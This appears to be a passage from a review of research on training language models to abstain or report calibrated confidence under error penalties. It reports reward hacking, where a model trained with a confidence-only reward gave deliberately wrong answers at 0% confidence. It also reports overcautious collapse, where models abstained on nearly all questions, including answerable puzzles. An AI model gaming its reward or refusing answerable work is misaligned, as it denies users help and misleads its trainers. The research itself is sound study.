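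Their medical experiment is more informative because it trained several copies of Qwen3-1.7B from the same starting point. Before penalty training, the model abstained on 6.6% of MedMCQA questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1, and on 5.9% when it stated a penalty of 5. The copy trained at a penalty of 1 abstained on 46%, and the copy trained at 5 abstained on 93%. When the second copy did answer, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained without a penalty. Training clearly caused the difference, but it involved up to 150 updates, each with eight attempts at 256 questions, which is enough to teach a model which questions it tends to get wrong. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that the model already had this ability than a result from ten updates on one prompt.

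High penalties could also make a model stop answering almost entirely. The medical model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on more than 99% of the questions. This was close to the best available policy, because at that penalty answering scores better than abstaining only when accuracy is above 91%, and none of the other medical models reached that accuracy even on the questions they chose to answer.

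The researchers saw a less reasonable collapse on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained at a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. The model trained at a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.559 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20, so a model could have given worthwhile answers. The penalty-10 model also nearly collapsed, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles at one stage of training, but it later abstained on only 10%.

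The puzzle models may also have learned when to stop working, which is different from judging whether a finished answer is likely to be right. Their replies had a length limit, and the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if they couldn't finish in time. The stated reason was time or effort in 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers read.

Training a model for one penalty did have a practical advantage over training its stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model on MATH with the RLCR reward, then accepted its answers only if its stated confidence reached the threshold for each penalty. With no penalty, the two methods did about equally well. At a penalty of 10, the RLCR model gave 42.7% correct answers and 2.6% wrong ones, while the model trained for that penalty gave 62.9% correct and 2.8% wrong. Many of the RLCR model's correct answers fell just below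 the 91% confidence threshold. However, training for one penalty would require a separate model for each level of stakes, and someone would have to choose which one to use.

### Choosing a reward for confidence

Rewarding accurate confidence can also make a model's answers less accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with a reward that depended only on the squared confidence error. The easiest way to get the maximum reward was to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. After training, the model's accuracy on easy maths problems was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% for a copy rewarded for correctness.

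Adding a point for correct answers removes this incentive only if the point is large enough. Suppose the reward is correctness minus twice the squared confidence error. A model with a true chance q of being right expects at most

q − 2q(1 − q) = q(2q − 1),

which is negative when q is below 50%. Replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on any question it is more likely to get wrong than right. On a version of the HotpotQA reading questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones.

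Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but giving up below 50% would be correct if the aim were to abstain according to an error penalty of 1. It is a problem when users have different thresholds and some would have wanted the model's best guess. No such threshold explains why the same reward also made the model give up on practically every problem in DeepMath-103K, another maths collection, although a copy trained for correctness got about 40% to 50% right.

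The researchers proved that a model gains nothing by failing deliberately when its reward is built by averaging over thresholds, like the one Wu and colleagues used. In their experiments, most such rewards kept accuracy close to that of training for correctness alone. One exception, which has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score, reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath-103K problems from 53% to 33%, even though it gives models no incentive to fail.

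*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) describes CARE, a more recent reward that addresses how well confidence ranks different answers. The method pools the model's answers to many questions and finds the confidence cut-off that accepts as many as possible while staying within a given tolerance, such as 5% errors. Correct answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it earn a reward that grows with their distance from the cut-off. Further rewards encourage the model to use a wide range of confidence figures, because models often give only round ones such as 80% or 90%.

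After CARE training, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 42.4% of questions on three maths tests with no more than 5% errors, compared with 0.8% after RLCR training. Overall accuracy was the same, so the difference came from how well the model's confidence ranked its answers. When the models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on other kinds of question, the share was 23.6% with CARE and 12.3% with RLCR. These figures use the best cut-off for each test, chosen using the correct answers, whereas a user would have to choose one beforehand. The advantage was also much smaller for Gemma 4 E2B, which reached only 0.7% on the maths tests after CARE training and 0% after RLCR. Like the averaged reward, CARE improves the confidence figure, but a user or program must still compare it with a threshold.

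### Fine-tuning a model on stated thresholds

Training on examples can make a model too reluctant to answer questions outside the subject it trained on. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tested a method that fine-tunes a model to answer questions it knows and decline the rest. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned this way on one collection of factual questions, its accuracy on another, TriviaQA, fell from 68% to 26%. A version trained with reinforcement learning to label its answers "sure" or "unsure" scored 62%.

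In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon used examples to train the released OLMo 3 7B to follow a stated threshold. Moon estimated the model's chance of being right on each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions from its converted P(True) score. If the prompt had no scoring rule, or had an instruction never to abstain, the training example always gave an answer. If the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, the example gave an answer only when the estimated chance was higher than the threshold.

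Moon trained three copies of a model and tested them at thresholds they had not seen. The copies answered 31% of the questions at the 50% threshold used in training but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where a model following the threshold would have answered more. They answered 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and 0% at 90%. At 75%, they scored no better than a model that never answered, and they withheld about 95% of the correct answers whose estimated chance of being correct was above the threshold.

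The copies' abstention also depended on the wording of the prompt, because they had learned to abstain under one familiar form of instruction. Adding the harmless line "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at 75% from 1% to more than 93%. When Moon stated the rule as points lost for an error, the copies answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

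Moon also checked what determined which questions the trained copies of OLMo 3 declined. Training OLMo 3 on another model's estimates worked about as well as training it on its own, so the copies had probably learned which questions are generally difficult. There was no clear sign that they were consulting their own knowledge.

These results fit the prediction that a model missing the capability would learn to abstain but not to adjust to new thresholds. However, two thresholds may have been too few to learn from. At the 90% threshold, only 3.3% of the examples gave an answer, so the model could have learned to abstain whenever it saw "90%".

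Moon therefore trained another copy at thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. It answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50%, and 5% at 75%, a threshold not used in training. It almost never declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, whereas the earlier copies had done so on 14.6% of questions. It also scored above the always-abstain baseline at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%. OLMo 3 could evidently learn to abstain more as the threshold rose.

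At the 75% threshold, the copy still did no better than if it had never answered. At thresholds it had not seen in training, its choices matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. When asked for a short reply, it again went back to answering, this time on 93% of questions. Moon trained only one such copy, with 50% more examples than before, so either the extra thresholds or the extra training could explain the gains. It is also unclear whether OLMo 3 could already use thresholds to some extent or learned to from the examples.

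Qwen2.5-7B did better with training on only the original two thresholds. At the 75% threshold, which was not used in training, its score rose from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question after training, and its own estimates worked better as training targets than another model's. It may have done better because it already abstained more at higher thresholds before training, with a rate of 53% at the 50% threshold and 59% at 90%, while OLMo 3 abstained less as the threshold rose. But Qwen's training examples were also more varied, with 29% of those at the 90% threshold giving an answer. Moon trained one copy and tested it on 500 questions, which is too little to tell whether the model or its examples made the difference.
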